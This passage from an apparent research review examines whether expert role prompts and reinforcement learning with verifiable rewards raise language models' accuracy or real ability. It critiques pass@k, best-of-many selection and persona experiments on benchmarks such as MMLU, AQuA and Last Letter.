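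No finite number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. After 16 failures in a row, the true solve rate could still be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after 256 it could still be as high as 1.2%. But a program that chose tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, so saying that a model "can solve" a problem means little if it gets many attempts. One correct answer in 256 attempts is hardly an ability by the philosophers' standard of reliable success.

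An average can also hide changes on individual problems. If a role lets the model solve five new problems but makes it fail five it solved without the role, the average pass@k stays the same. A researcher therefore has to list which problems the model solved under each prompt, then repeat the test to find out how many of the differences were due to chance.

### The same question about reinforcement learning

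Researchers have debated the distinction between better use of an ability and more ability most thoroughly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a main method for training reasoning models. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make correct attempts more likely. Because RLVR changes the weights, researchers can't settle by definition whether it adds ability.

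Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family of open models. They took up to 1,024 samples per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained ones caught up and usually overtook them. These are the percentages from one training run, on 821 competition problems that the model did not see in training:

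| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

This is close to the physicist role in the invented example. Single-attempt accuracy almost triples, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts (pass@256) does not rise. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. The evidence that the range narrows is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't grow. When they compared six training algorithms on the same problems, pass@256 was between 67.0 and 69.7, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model.

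They also checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. They read its reasoning on 25 very hard school mathematics problems that it had answered correctly at least once, and found a valid solution for 24. On the AIME, they found one for 5 out of 6 problems, after leaving out an ambiguous case. Their lists of solved problems agree with the averages. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Solving that one could reflect a new ability, or the starting model's correct solutions could be too rare to have appeared in the samples.

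The same test can also detect a gain in ability. Yue and colleagues used it on a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The trained model beat its base model with both few and many attempts.

### The replies

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If only one succeeds, the estimated solve rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Further training on the problem can't improve its pass@256, but it makes the model rely more on a few solutions, and the model can lose rare solutions to other problems as a result. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the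 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though the model stopped solving a larger number of others. They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. This contradicts the claim that RLVR can never raise pass@256. It is less clear whether the model acquired a new skill, because with no correct attempts to reward, this training could only make wrong answers less likely. That might have raised the chance of a correct solution from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

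Other replies concern how a model combines skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 512 attempts. When the starting model had mastered the component skills, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts, as expected if it had learned to combine them in a new way. When the starting model had instead memorised the combined task, it caught up with the trained model within 32 attempts, so training had only made existing solutions more likely.

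*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Each of its problems was a chain of small algebra exercises, with the result of one feeding into the next. Through reinforcement learning, a model that had seen two-part chains in earlier training learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but a model that knew only the individual exercises didn't improve at all. This conflicts with earlier results, as the paper acknowledges. The artificial tasks made it possible to control what each model already knew, but they leave it uncertain how often ordinary mathematics meets either condition.

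*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that narrows the apparent disagreement between the two sides. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the solution in 12% of single attempts. One could call this better use, because the model has learned no new kind of step, or more ability, because a problem that was practically impossible for it is now fairly easy.

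By the same argument, a role prompt that made a model more careful at every step could let it solve more problems within a given budget without teaching it anything. The effect should then be larger for problems with longer solutions, which a study could check by sorting its problems by number of steps.

The dispute was still open in November 2026. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that making existing solutions more likely cannot explain all the gains from reinforcement learning, because a model may have the parts of a solution without ever having produced the whole. It also cites experiments in which the training mostly made models carry out familiar methods more reliably, while poor planning still stopped them on newer problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the network's internals and concluded that RLVR changes which outputs the model favours, but not how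 it represents errors in arithmetic. Both could be right, since a model might learn to combine steps in new ways without changing how it handles each one. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a much larger scale would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

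## Expert roles on questions with checkable answers

In most experiments on expert roles, the model answers each question once per prompt, so these experiments measure accuracy and not pass@k. The results of two large experiments on open models seem to conflict even on accuracy.

### The same roles for every question

Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, first reported that roles help. They gave three small models 2,457 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on subjects from law to physics. Adding a role improved performance by at least 20% compared with the question alone. Expertise did not seem to explain the gain well, because roles from school, work and social life, such as a classmate or a friend, tended to do better than occupations, and a role from the question's own field did not do significantly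 better than one from another field. If almost any added sentence raises the score, the question alone may just have been a poor prompt for these models.

Zheng and colleagues then repeated the experiment with newer models and reached the opposite conclusion. Their revised 2024 paper, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, covers nine open models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and 2,410 MMLU questions. The 162 roles included scientist, physicist and chemist, but also baker, father-in-law and "Medical Diagnostic AI". Each role had four wordings: "You are a physicist", "Imagine you are a physicist", and two in which the model was talking to a physicist. That makes about 1.6 million prompts for each model.

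None of the 162 roles beat the neutral control, and some did worse. With so many roles tested, this is a fairly strong negative result. Roles from the question's own field did better than other roles, but only by about 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer in 250 questions.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether three properties predict how well a role works: how common the role's name is in books, how predictable the prompt is to the model, and how close the prompt is in meaning to the question. Closeness to the question was by far the most reliable predictor, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁴, against 0.03 for the role's frequency and 0.02 for the prompt's predictability. A physicist prompt is close in meaning to a physics question, so this result might reflect expertise, or a prompt might help a little just by mentioning the right subject.

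Zheng and colleagues told the chat models to reply with only the number of the chosen option. The scores therefore reflect what a model can recall or work out without writing down its reasoning, and the test would have missed a role that helps by making the model reason at greater length.

### Picking the best role afterwards

For each question, Zheng and colleagues also checked whether any of the roles had led to the right answer. A model that always received such a role would have scored significantly higher than it did with no role. This seems to suggest that each question has an expert role that suits it and that the only difficulty is finding it.

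An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, and that any change to the prompt makes it guess again. About a quarter of its guesses are right, so it scores about 70 with every role. But with 162 roles, it will almost certainly guess each of the 40 questions correctly under at least one of them. Picking the best role for each question therefore gives a score close to 100, even though the model knows the same 60 answers under every role.

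This is pass@k with 162 prompts in place of *k* samples. The real gain is smaller than in the example, because a model often repeats the same mistake whatever its role. A user would also need the answer key to pick the right role afterwards.

Expertise would leave a pattern that luck does not. The physicist would be the best role for physics questions more often than the baker, and this would carry over to new questions, so a program could learn it. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a role before seeing the result:

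- taking the role whose prompt is closest in meaning to the question;
- training a classifier to recognise the question's field, then using the role from that field that did best on other questions;
- training a classifier to predict the best role directly;
- asking the model to pick its own role.

These methods often did no better than a role chosen at random. The field classifier in the 2023 version was right 78% of the time, so recognising the subject was not the main obstacle. The effect of a role also carried over poorly from one model to another. In the same version, the rankings of role categories on Flan-T5 and Llama 2 had a correlation of only 0.35. AI roles came last on Flan-T5 and fifth on Llama 2.

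A user can still make use of this variation without knowing the correct answers. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy on reasoning tasks by selecting between an answer given with a role and one given without. But two answers are more likely than one to include a correct answer, even if neither was given with a role. To show that the role helped, a researcher would have to compare this method with selecting between two answers given without a role.

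### Three measures of what a role should do

Luz de Araujo and colleagues began by asking how a role ought to affect accuracy, and built a measure for each of three requirements.

The first requirement is that an expert in the subject should do no worse than the model with no role:

expertise advantage = accuracy with the expert role − accuracy with no role

The second is that details with no bearing on the task, such as a name, should make no difference. The measure for this takes the worst result in a group of irrelevant roles and should equal zero:

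robustness = lowest value of [ accuracy with an irrelevant role − accuracy with no role ]

The third is that details that do bear on the task should change accuracy in the expected direction. A college graduate should beat someone who only finished primary school, for example. The measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of roles. When there are no ties, it is:

fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

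Suppose a model scores 62% when prompted as a general physics expert, 60% as an expert in mechanics and 65% as an expert in collisions. Accuracy should rise with specialization. It does in two of the three pairs and falls in the other, so fidelity is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Fidelity would be 1 if every pair followed the expected order and −1 if every pair reversed it.

The nine models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 items. Fourteen tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and seven were branches of competition mathematics. The rest covered school arithmetic, popular misconceptions and several kinds of reasoning. Luz de Araujo and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which made each model's answer to a given prompt repeatable.

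Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested two kinds of expert role. The static kind stayed the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in physics" for all 1,299 physics questions. For the dynamic kind, Gemma-2-27B read each question and wrote three roles for it, which they call broad, focused and niche. They first showed Gemma some examples, including one that resembles the carts problem, in which a small cart at rest takes part in an elastic collision. The three roles for that example are an expert in physics, an expert in classical mechanics and an expert in elastic collisions.

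### Small gains from experts, large losses from names

Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. A role with no effect would score 100% on this measure, so the number of clear improvements is more informative. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks (10 of 27) with focused experts and getting significantly worse on none. With niche experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks (6 of 27) and improved on 3, even though it had written those roles itself. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in 27 tasks, so it probably doesn't explain either result.

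The effects were fairly consistent across models. Expert roles improved accuracy on history questions or left it unchanged, but in physics and engineering they lowered it or made no difference.

Irrelevant details had larger effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, as in "Your favorite color is green". In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. The share of tasks with a significant effect ranged from 14% (Qwen2.5-3B with colours) to 59% (Llama-3.1-70B with colours and Llama-3.1-8B with names).

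These percentages are high partly because the measure keeps only the worst of several roles. If each name or colour independently had a 2.5% chance of producing a significantly lower score by luck, the worst of twelve names would look harmful on 26% of the tasks, and the worst of six colours on 14%. Luck could account for the lowest figure, but not for 59% of tasks or a drop of almost 30 points. Some of the lost points may also come from the scoring, because a program extracted each answer by looking for set patterns and would count a correct answer in an unexpected format as wrong.

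But on 3% to 14% of the tasks, depending on the model, every irrelevant role in a group did significantly better than no role. An expert role would probably look helpful on such a task, but an irrelevant role such as "Your name is Gustavo" would too.

To find the average effects, Luz de Araujo and colleagues fitted regressions over all models and tasks. Focused and niche experts brought significant gains, while broad and static experts brought gains too small to distinguish from zero. Names and colours significantly lowered accuracy. The regressions also give the value of each step up in an attribute, from which the difference between the lowest and highest levels follows:

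| Attribute | Levels, from lowest to highest | Points per step | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Uneducated, primary, middle school, high school, college, graduate | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Match with the subject | Expert in another field, in a related field, in the same field | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Specialization | Broad, focused, niche | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that all steps are equal, which isn't quite true of education because the graduate role fell out of order. The education scale also starts with an uneducated character, so much of the 3.5 points may come from roles with little education lowering accuracy, not from highly educated roles raising it. Individual models often didn't follow the expected order. Specialization was not significantly related to accuracy in 74% to 88% of the tasks. Education mattered most for the largest Llama and Gemma models, whose accuracy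 followed the character's schooling on 51% to 88% of the tasks. It made little consistent difference to any Qwen model.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tried to correct these faults with more elaborate prompts. One told the model to use the role's expertise and ignore irrelevant details. Another had the model answer without a role and then revise its answer with one. A third combined the two methods. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, these prompts reduced the harm from irrelevant details and kept expert roles from hurting performance. The prompts made smaller models worse on both measures.

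### Roles that name the topic

The two experiments agree wherever they tested the same thing.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,410, all multiple-choice | 21,575, including 6,319 maths problems with free-form answers |
| Requirement for a good role | Higher accuracy than with no role | Accuracy no lower than with no role |
| Fixed roles | None beat the control | No significant average gain |
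| Role from the right field instead of a wrong one | About 0.4 points | About 0.4 points |
| Roles written for each question | None | Significant average gain from focused and niche experts |

They disagree only about roles written for each question. A fixed role is at a disadvantage because a physicist who answers all of MMLU also has to answer questions on law and psychology, so any benefit in physics would nearly vanish from the average. This can't be the whole explanation, because roles in the right field had only a tiny advantage in both experiments. In the second experiment, a fixed expert role that matched its task also brought no significant average gain.

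A role written for each question can also carry a hint about the topic. One of the examples that Luz de Araujo and colleagues showed to Gemma asks for the remainder when the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199 is divided by 7, and the niche role is an expert in modular arithmetic. That phrase names the method, which would help a student on an exam even if the student were not an expert. "You are an expert in math" adds no such hint, since the question is plainly about mathematics. If such hints cause the gain, it should grow as the role becomes more specific, and on average it did.

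The clearest example comes from a task about conflicting knowledge. The model reads a passage in which the task's creators have replaced the correct person with someone else, and it has to answer from the passage, not from memory. The sample niche role for this task is an expert in using information from passages about musical authorship, "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This wording is an instruction for getting the answer that counts as correct. Any gain from it would presumably be as large without the expert role.

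Hints can also mislead. Another example pairs a school problem about a house that costs three times as much as its lot with an expert in linear systems. One line of arithmetic solves the problem, so a model that follows the hint might choose an unnecessarily complicated method. Mislabelled questions could be one reason Gemma-2-27B did worse with niche experts. Another could be that a model gains little from a hint it could have written itself.

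The gains from these roles increased with model size, which fits the explanation less well. If the roles helped mainly because a fairly capable model had read the question for a weaker one, the smallest models should have gained most. Perhaps larger models are better at using a hint or at playing the expert.

A third prompt that names the topic without assigning a role would separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the role. A researcher could compare the plain question with "This question is about modular arithmetic" and "You are an expert in modular arithmetic". If the last two scored the same, the role would have added nothing beyond the hint. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not include such a prompt, so their gains are an upper limit on the effect of the role itself.

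### Tests on a 2026 model

The models in both experiments are old, and none is a reasoning model. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and Flan-T5 came out earlier. Later results on fixed roles are also mostly negative. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), for instance, even the shortest expert role lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%.

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested scientist roles on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model from September 2026. He works for K-Dense, the company that publishes a collection of 503 professional profiles, each meant to make a model reason like a particular kind of scientist or engineer. A profile starts with a sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", followed by about 2,500 words on methods, tools and common mistakes. Kassis compared five system prompts on nine sets of questions, most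 of them scientific or medical. A program marked the answers, and 4,488 questions had a valid answer under all five prompts.

| System prompt | Average difference from "You are a helpful assistant" |
|---|---|
| Only the opening sentence of the matching profile | −0.1 points |
| General guide to scientific rigour | +0.3 points |
| Full profile from an unrelated profession | −0.3 points |
| Full profile from the matching profession | −0.6 points |

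Kassis reports the last figure directly, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2, and the others follow from his comparisons, within rounding. The one-sentence role, which is what most people mean by a role prompt, made practically no difference. The matching profiles did no better than the unrelated ones, even though the unrelated ones included a mammal specialist for quantum mechanics and a neuroscientist for physical chemistry. The matching profiles also made the model write 1.5 to 2.3 times as much, including its reasoning, but the extra text didn't improve the answers.

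The baseline prompt in this experiment also assigns a mild role, and one set of chemistry questions was too easy to reveal much difference between prompts, since the model scored above 90% with all of them. Still, on hard graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, where the model had room to improve, the matching profile raised its score only from 71.4% to 72.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

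On the same questions, technical failures could have been mistaken for a large effect of the profile. On the first pass, 28% of calls with the short baseline prompt failed for technical reasons, compared with about 1% with the full profile. Counting failed calls as wrong answers gives an accuracy of 54.0% for the baseline and 71.6% for the full profile, an apparent gain of almost 18 points. The unrelated profile scored 71.9% on the same count. Longer prompts failed less often, for reasons Kassis could not establish, and the advantage disappeared once he repeated the failed calls.

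In a second test, the model had to analyse real biological data with software tools. It solved 56.7% of 60 problems with the baseline and 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile. The software resent the long profile at every step, so those runs used up their token allowance sooner, and more of them stopped before giving an answer. Among the first-run attempts that finished, the success rates were 87.8% and 87.9%. The profile may have lowered the score by using up tokens rather than by making the model's reasoning worse, although comparing only finished attempts can't prove that.

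Kassis's negative result is easier to believe because his employer had more to gain from a positive one, but he tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting. He cites Basil and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent benefit from expert roles on difficult science questions across six models. Kassis matched his profiles to a field, such as acoustics or number theory, rather than to the individual question, so they resemble the static experts of 2025 more than the niche ones. His experiment did not test whether "You are an expert in elastic collisions" would still help a model of this generation.

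## Role prompts that lengthen the reasoning

The strongest published result in favour of role prompts comes from *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), in which ChatGPT had to join the last letters of four words. ChatGPT got 23.8% of these puzzles right when given only the question, and 84.2% when also given a role. Kong and colleagues think the role made ChatGPT write out its reasoning. If so, accuracy rose because the style of the answers changed.

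### A teacher, a coin and a recorder

Kong and colleagues wrote a role-setting prompt by hand for each role. For arithmetic, they told ChatGPT that it was an excellent maths teacher and that the user was one of its students. They then sampled several replies and kept the one that seemed most immersed in the role, which they call the role-feedback prompt. In the arithmetic reply, ChatGPT promises clear explanations and ends by inviting the student to "dive into the world of mathematics". They put the same two messages before every question, so ChatGPT always read a conversation in which it had already accepted the role.

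They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at temperature zero on twelve datasets. Six consist of arithmetic word problems, including AQuA (254 multiple-choice algebra questions), SVAMP and GSM8K. Two test common sense and one tests date calculations. The other three are Last Letter, the puzzle described above; Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone; and Shuffled Objects, in which people swap things and the model must work out who ends up with what. The model played the coin in Coin Flip and the recorder of the swaps in Shuffled Objects.

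They compared the role with the plain question and with step-by-step prompting, which Kojima and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
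| Last Letter | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Shuffled Objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

The role prompt beat the plain question on ten of the twelve datasets and step-by-step prompting on nine. Kong and colleagues concluded that a role implicitly triggers a chain of thought, and that in some fields this chain is more effective than one the prompt explicitly asks for. They supported the claim about triggering with sample answers and did not measure answer length.

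### Why written steps can raise accuracy

A language model does a limited amount of work for each token. Its network is a stack of layers, and the text passes through the stack once before the software picks the next token. With *L* layers, the calculation behind one token can therefore contain at most *L* operations that each depend on the one before. Each written token becomes input for the next pass, so if the model writes *n* tokens of working before its answer, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows to:

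(n + 1) × L

A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens before its answer can perform up to 3,232 sequential operations instead of 32. This is an upper limit because some of those tokens may be pleasantries that don't help solve the problem.

The written tokens also store intermediate results. In one Shuffled Objects puzzle, Alice has an orange ball, Bob a purple present and Claire a blue present. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Bob and Claire, which leaves Alice with the purple present. A model that answers at once has to track all three swaps inside the network. If it instead writes "Alice has blue, Claire has orange" after the first swap, it can read those positions from its own text, so each later step needs only the last line and one more swap.

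The role prompt itself can't store such results. Models like ChatGPT process each token using only the text before it, so a role placed before the question is processed without any information about the swaps. A role can add useful computation only by changing what the model writes afterwards. A teacher role might do this because teachers explain their solutions, so the simulator framing and the extra-computation argument can both be right about the same result. The recorder's case can be explained without a theory of characters, because the line "fully record the whole process" in its role-setting prompt is practically a request for steps.

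If role prompts help only by making the model write out more steps, the gain is real but comes from the steps. A role should then help little on tasks where the model writes out its steps anyway, and any other instruction that produces the same steps should help as much.

### Comparing the role with a request for steps

Kong and colleagues noted that ChatGPT, given only the question, wrote out its reasoning on nine of their twelve datasets. On the other three, Last Letter, Coin Flip and Shuffled Objects, it gave the answer with little or no working.

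Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, later used the same twelve datasets with three other models and a simpler role. A language model read each question and named a suitable job, and the role prompt was just "You are a" followed by that job. Averaging the published scores over the two groups of datasets gives these changes from the plain question, in percentage points:

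| Model and addition | Nine datasets with written steps | Last Letter, Coin Flip, Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), "Let's think step by step" | −0.9 | +35.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), role | +3.2 | +41.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), role | +0.8 | +31.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024), role | +1.9 | +14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, role | +0.2 | +0.7 |

For all three OpenAI models, most of the role's total gain comes from the three datasets on which ChatGPT had skipped the working, from about 72% for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to about 93% for GPT-4. A role raised GPT-4's score on Last Letter from 19.8% to 92.8%. Llama 3, a far smaller model, scored 86.4% there without a role and 86.1% with one. Without a role, Llama 3 probably spelled the words out unasked while GPT-4 did not, since Llama 3 is unlikely to be so much better at reading the last letter of a word. However, Kim and colleagues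 did not report answer lengths either.

Across those three datasets, the explicit request for steps did about as well as the role, though it was well behind on Last Letter and ahead on the other two. Most of the gap on Last Letter disappeared when Kong and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and took the most common one, with step-by-step prompting reaching 88.6% and the role 92.0%. Ten answers from the plain prompt reached only 38.2%, far less than one answer with the role, so the steps were a much better use of computation than repeated attempts without them. The role added very little to reasoning capability, though, because the model could solve nearly all the same puzzles when asked for steps without a role.

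Longer reasoning explains the gains on AQuA and SVAMP less well. ChatGPT already wrote out its steps on both, and asking for them added a point at most, but the role added 10.3 points on AQuA and 8.5 on SVAMP. Kong and colleagues give an example from SVAMP in which Robin has 21 packages of gum and 45 of candy, with 9 pieces in each, and ChatGPT must work out how many pieces of candy he has. With the step-by-step request, it correctly found 405 pieces of candy, but then added the 189 pieces of gum and answered 594. With the role, it stopped at 405. In this example, the role helped because ChatGPT left out an unnecessary step, not because it reasoned at greater length.

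But the comparison on AQuA is biased towards the role prompt, because Kong and colleagues developed that prompt on the same 254 questions. A single line telling ChatGPT that it was a maths teacher scored 57.1%, and more elaborate versions scored 60.2%, 61.4% and 63.8%. The last two versions differ only in the invitation to dive into the world of mathematics, which apparently accounts for six questions. The step-by-step prompt had one fixed wording and was not tuned in this way. With voting, the role prompt's lead over it shrank from 9.9 points to 3.1 points (about eight questions).

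The gain on SVAMP is more convincing, since that dataset has 1,000 questions and wasn't used to choose the wording. But expertise can't explain most of it. Playing a police officer raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 7.0 points on SVAMP and 6.3 on AQuA, compared with 8.5 and 10.3 for playing a teacher. A farmer did about as well as the police officer, and a mathematician was at most half a point better than either. A doctor scored slightly below the plain question on SVAMP. Perhaps most of these conversations led ChatGPT to write as if it were explaining things to a visitor, and that changed how it laid out a solution.

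Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to immersion in the role. To rule out prompt length as the cause, they replaced the immersive reply on Last Letter with generic offers of help. The immersive reply scored 84.2% and the generic ones scored between 69.4% and 75.6%, even when they were twice as long, so length is not the cause. But the immersive reply, unlike the generic ones, also restates the task, which is to create new words by joining the last letters of several words. It doesn't mention being a teacher. An instruction that repeated the task without any role might have gained as much, but Kong and colleagues did not try one.

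Kim and colleagues tried something similar on AQuA. They replaced the role with an instruction to solve the maths question and come up with a correct answer. GPT-3.5 scored 65.4% with the instruction and 65.7% with the role, a difference of one question. With both together, it scored 63.0%. The instruction doesn't ask for steps, so we can learn little about the chain of thought from this result, but it shows that an instruction without a character can match a role prompt.

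The effect also depends on the version of the model. GPT-3.5 from June 2023 needed the full teacher conversation to reach 63.8% on AQuA, while the January 2024 version scored 62.6% on the plain question. Other models of the time gained less. On Last Letter, the teacher prompt raised Llama-2-70B-Chat from 18.8% to 25.8% and Vicuna-33B from 2.2% to 5.2%.

### Right answers that a role turned wrong

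Kim and colleagues also compared the answers to each question with and without the role. These are the changes in each direction, as shares of all questions:

| Dataset | Wrong without the role, right with it | Right without the role, wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 12.3% | 10.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | 18.1% | 12.9% |
| Coin Flip | 4.0% | 18.0% |

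In one example, the puzzle about Alice's present, the model answered correctly without a role, but as a "Gift Exchange Analyst" it wrongly said that Alice had the orange ball. In another, the model chose the role of civil engineer because a maths problem was set on a building site, and it got the problem wrong.

On AQuA, the role corrected 40 answers and spoiled 35. Asking the same question twice without the role could produce a similar pattern, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often that happens, so we can't tell how many of these changes the role caused. On Coin Flip, the role corrected 20 answers and spoiled 90, a loss too large to be luck. That loss is also hard to reconcile with their averages over three runs, in which the role raised both OpenAI models' Coin Flip scores by 9 to 12 points and lowered Llama 3's by half a point. They don't say which model the comparison comes from.

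Their remedy, Jekyll & Hyde, has the model solve the question once with the role and once without, then judge which solution is better. Language models often favour whichever solution comes first, so the model judges the pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, it tries again, and after five attempts without agreement the system declines to answer.

With GPT-4, the method raised the average score over the twelve datasets by 10 points compared with the plain question. The role alone raised it by 8.5 points, and choosing between the answers added the other 1.5. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored 68.2% without the role, 74.8% with it, and 76.9% with the full method.

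The method runs the model four or five times per question, so a fair comparison is a vote among the same number of plain answers. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored 76.9% with Jekyll & Hyde and 70.9% with the vote, while Llama 3 scored 54.1% with Jekyll & Hyde and 60.6% with the vote. The vote also scored slightly higher on Shuffled Objects. A weaker model may therefore gain more from repeating the plain question than from judging its own answers, whether or not a role is used.

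The choice of role added noise as well. Kim and colleagues wrote three roles for AQuA that most people would consider interchangeable: maths teacher, mathematician and maths tutor. Llama 3's scores with them had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so a single comparison between one role and no role on this dataset is weak evidence of whether roles help.

### A role on top of step-by-step prompting

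The most direct way to isolate the effect of a role is to compare two prompts that both ask for steps, with the role added to only one. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came close to this. They tested 20 models, from 2-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4.1, on seven datasets. Their prompt told the model to use its knowledge as, for example, an expert mathematician "to think step-by-step before answering". They report that it beat both the plain question and "Let's think step by step" in about two-thirds of cases, by as much as 44 points.

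Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Khan and colleagues reported only the best of six results for each open model and dataset. They tried two roles from a fixed list, each in three positions in the prompt. If the roles made no difference and all eight prompts, six with a role and two without, were equally good, a prompt with a role would still score best in 75% of cases.

Across the 20 models, the median advantage of the best role over "Let's think step by step" was 3.7 points on AQuA and 0.5 points on GSM8K. If changing the prompt alters answers on AQuA as often as in the table above, the best of six equally good prompts would beat a seventh by roughly 3 points through luck, which is most of the median gain there. Khan and colleagues did no significance tests, and they advise readers not to take small gains as proof that the method is better.

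The 44-point gain came from Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 23.2% to 67.3%. AQuA has five options per question, so 23.2% is close to guessing. Yet the same model solved 85.2% of the GSM8K problems with the same request for steps. The scoring program generally took the first text that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. It probably misread many of Gemma's replies, and the role prompt may have helped mainly by making the model state its answer in a form the program could find.

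### Models that reason by default

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt contains a role, so they would spell out the four words or track the swaps anyway. We would therefore learn little about these models from the three datasets that accounted for most of the gain in 2023. A role could still lead them to choose better steps, as it may have done with Robin's candy, but it should no longer help by getting them to write steps at all.

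Khan and colleagues tested no reasoning models and say the effect of roles on them is unexplored. But they argue that role prompts are still useful because an ordinary model with a role costs less to run than a reasoning model. That supports using cheaper models but leaves open whether a role improves the answers of a model that already reasons.

The most relevant measurement is Kassis's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A one-sentence role made practically no difference, and long profiles made the model write more without improving its answers. In 2023, the extra text supplied reasoning steps that would otherwise have been missing, but Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to have included enough of them already. However, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that on some tasks, any role, expert or not, helped models trained on a reasoning model's output.

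There is also indirect evidence from programming. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave 1,055 programming problems to two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The prompts gave the model no character to play but described the user, for instance as a junior developer from Brazil. Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems without a description and 66.0% on average with one. All 18 descriptions lowered its score, but only one did so significantly. The small effect of these irrelevant details is at least consistent with the expectation that a sentence of context has little effect on reasoning models.

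GPT-OSS-120B appeared to improve by 3.4 to 5.7 points with the descriptions. However, many of its answers are missing, often because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning, even after Gupta and colleagues had raised the limit to 64,000. It gave no usable answer to 26% of the problems without a description and to about 19% with one. That gap could create or hide a difference of several points, depending on how one counts the missing answers. A prompt could now raise a model's score by getting it to stop reasoning sooner, whereas in 2023 ChatGPT failed at Last Letter because it wrote too little.

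## What an expert role changes in open-ended answers

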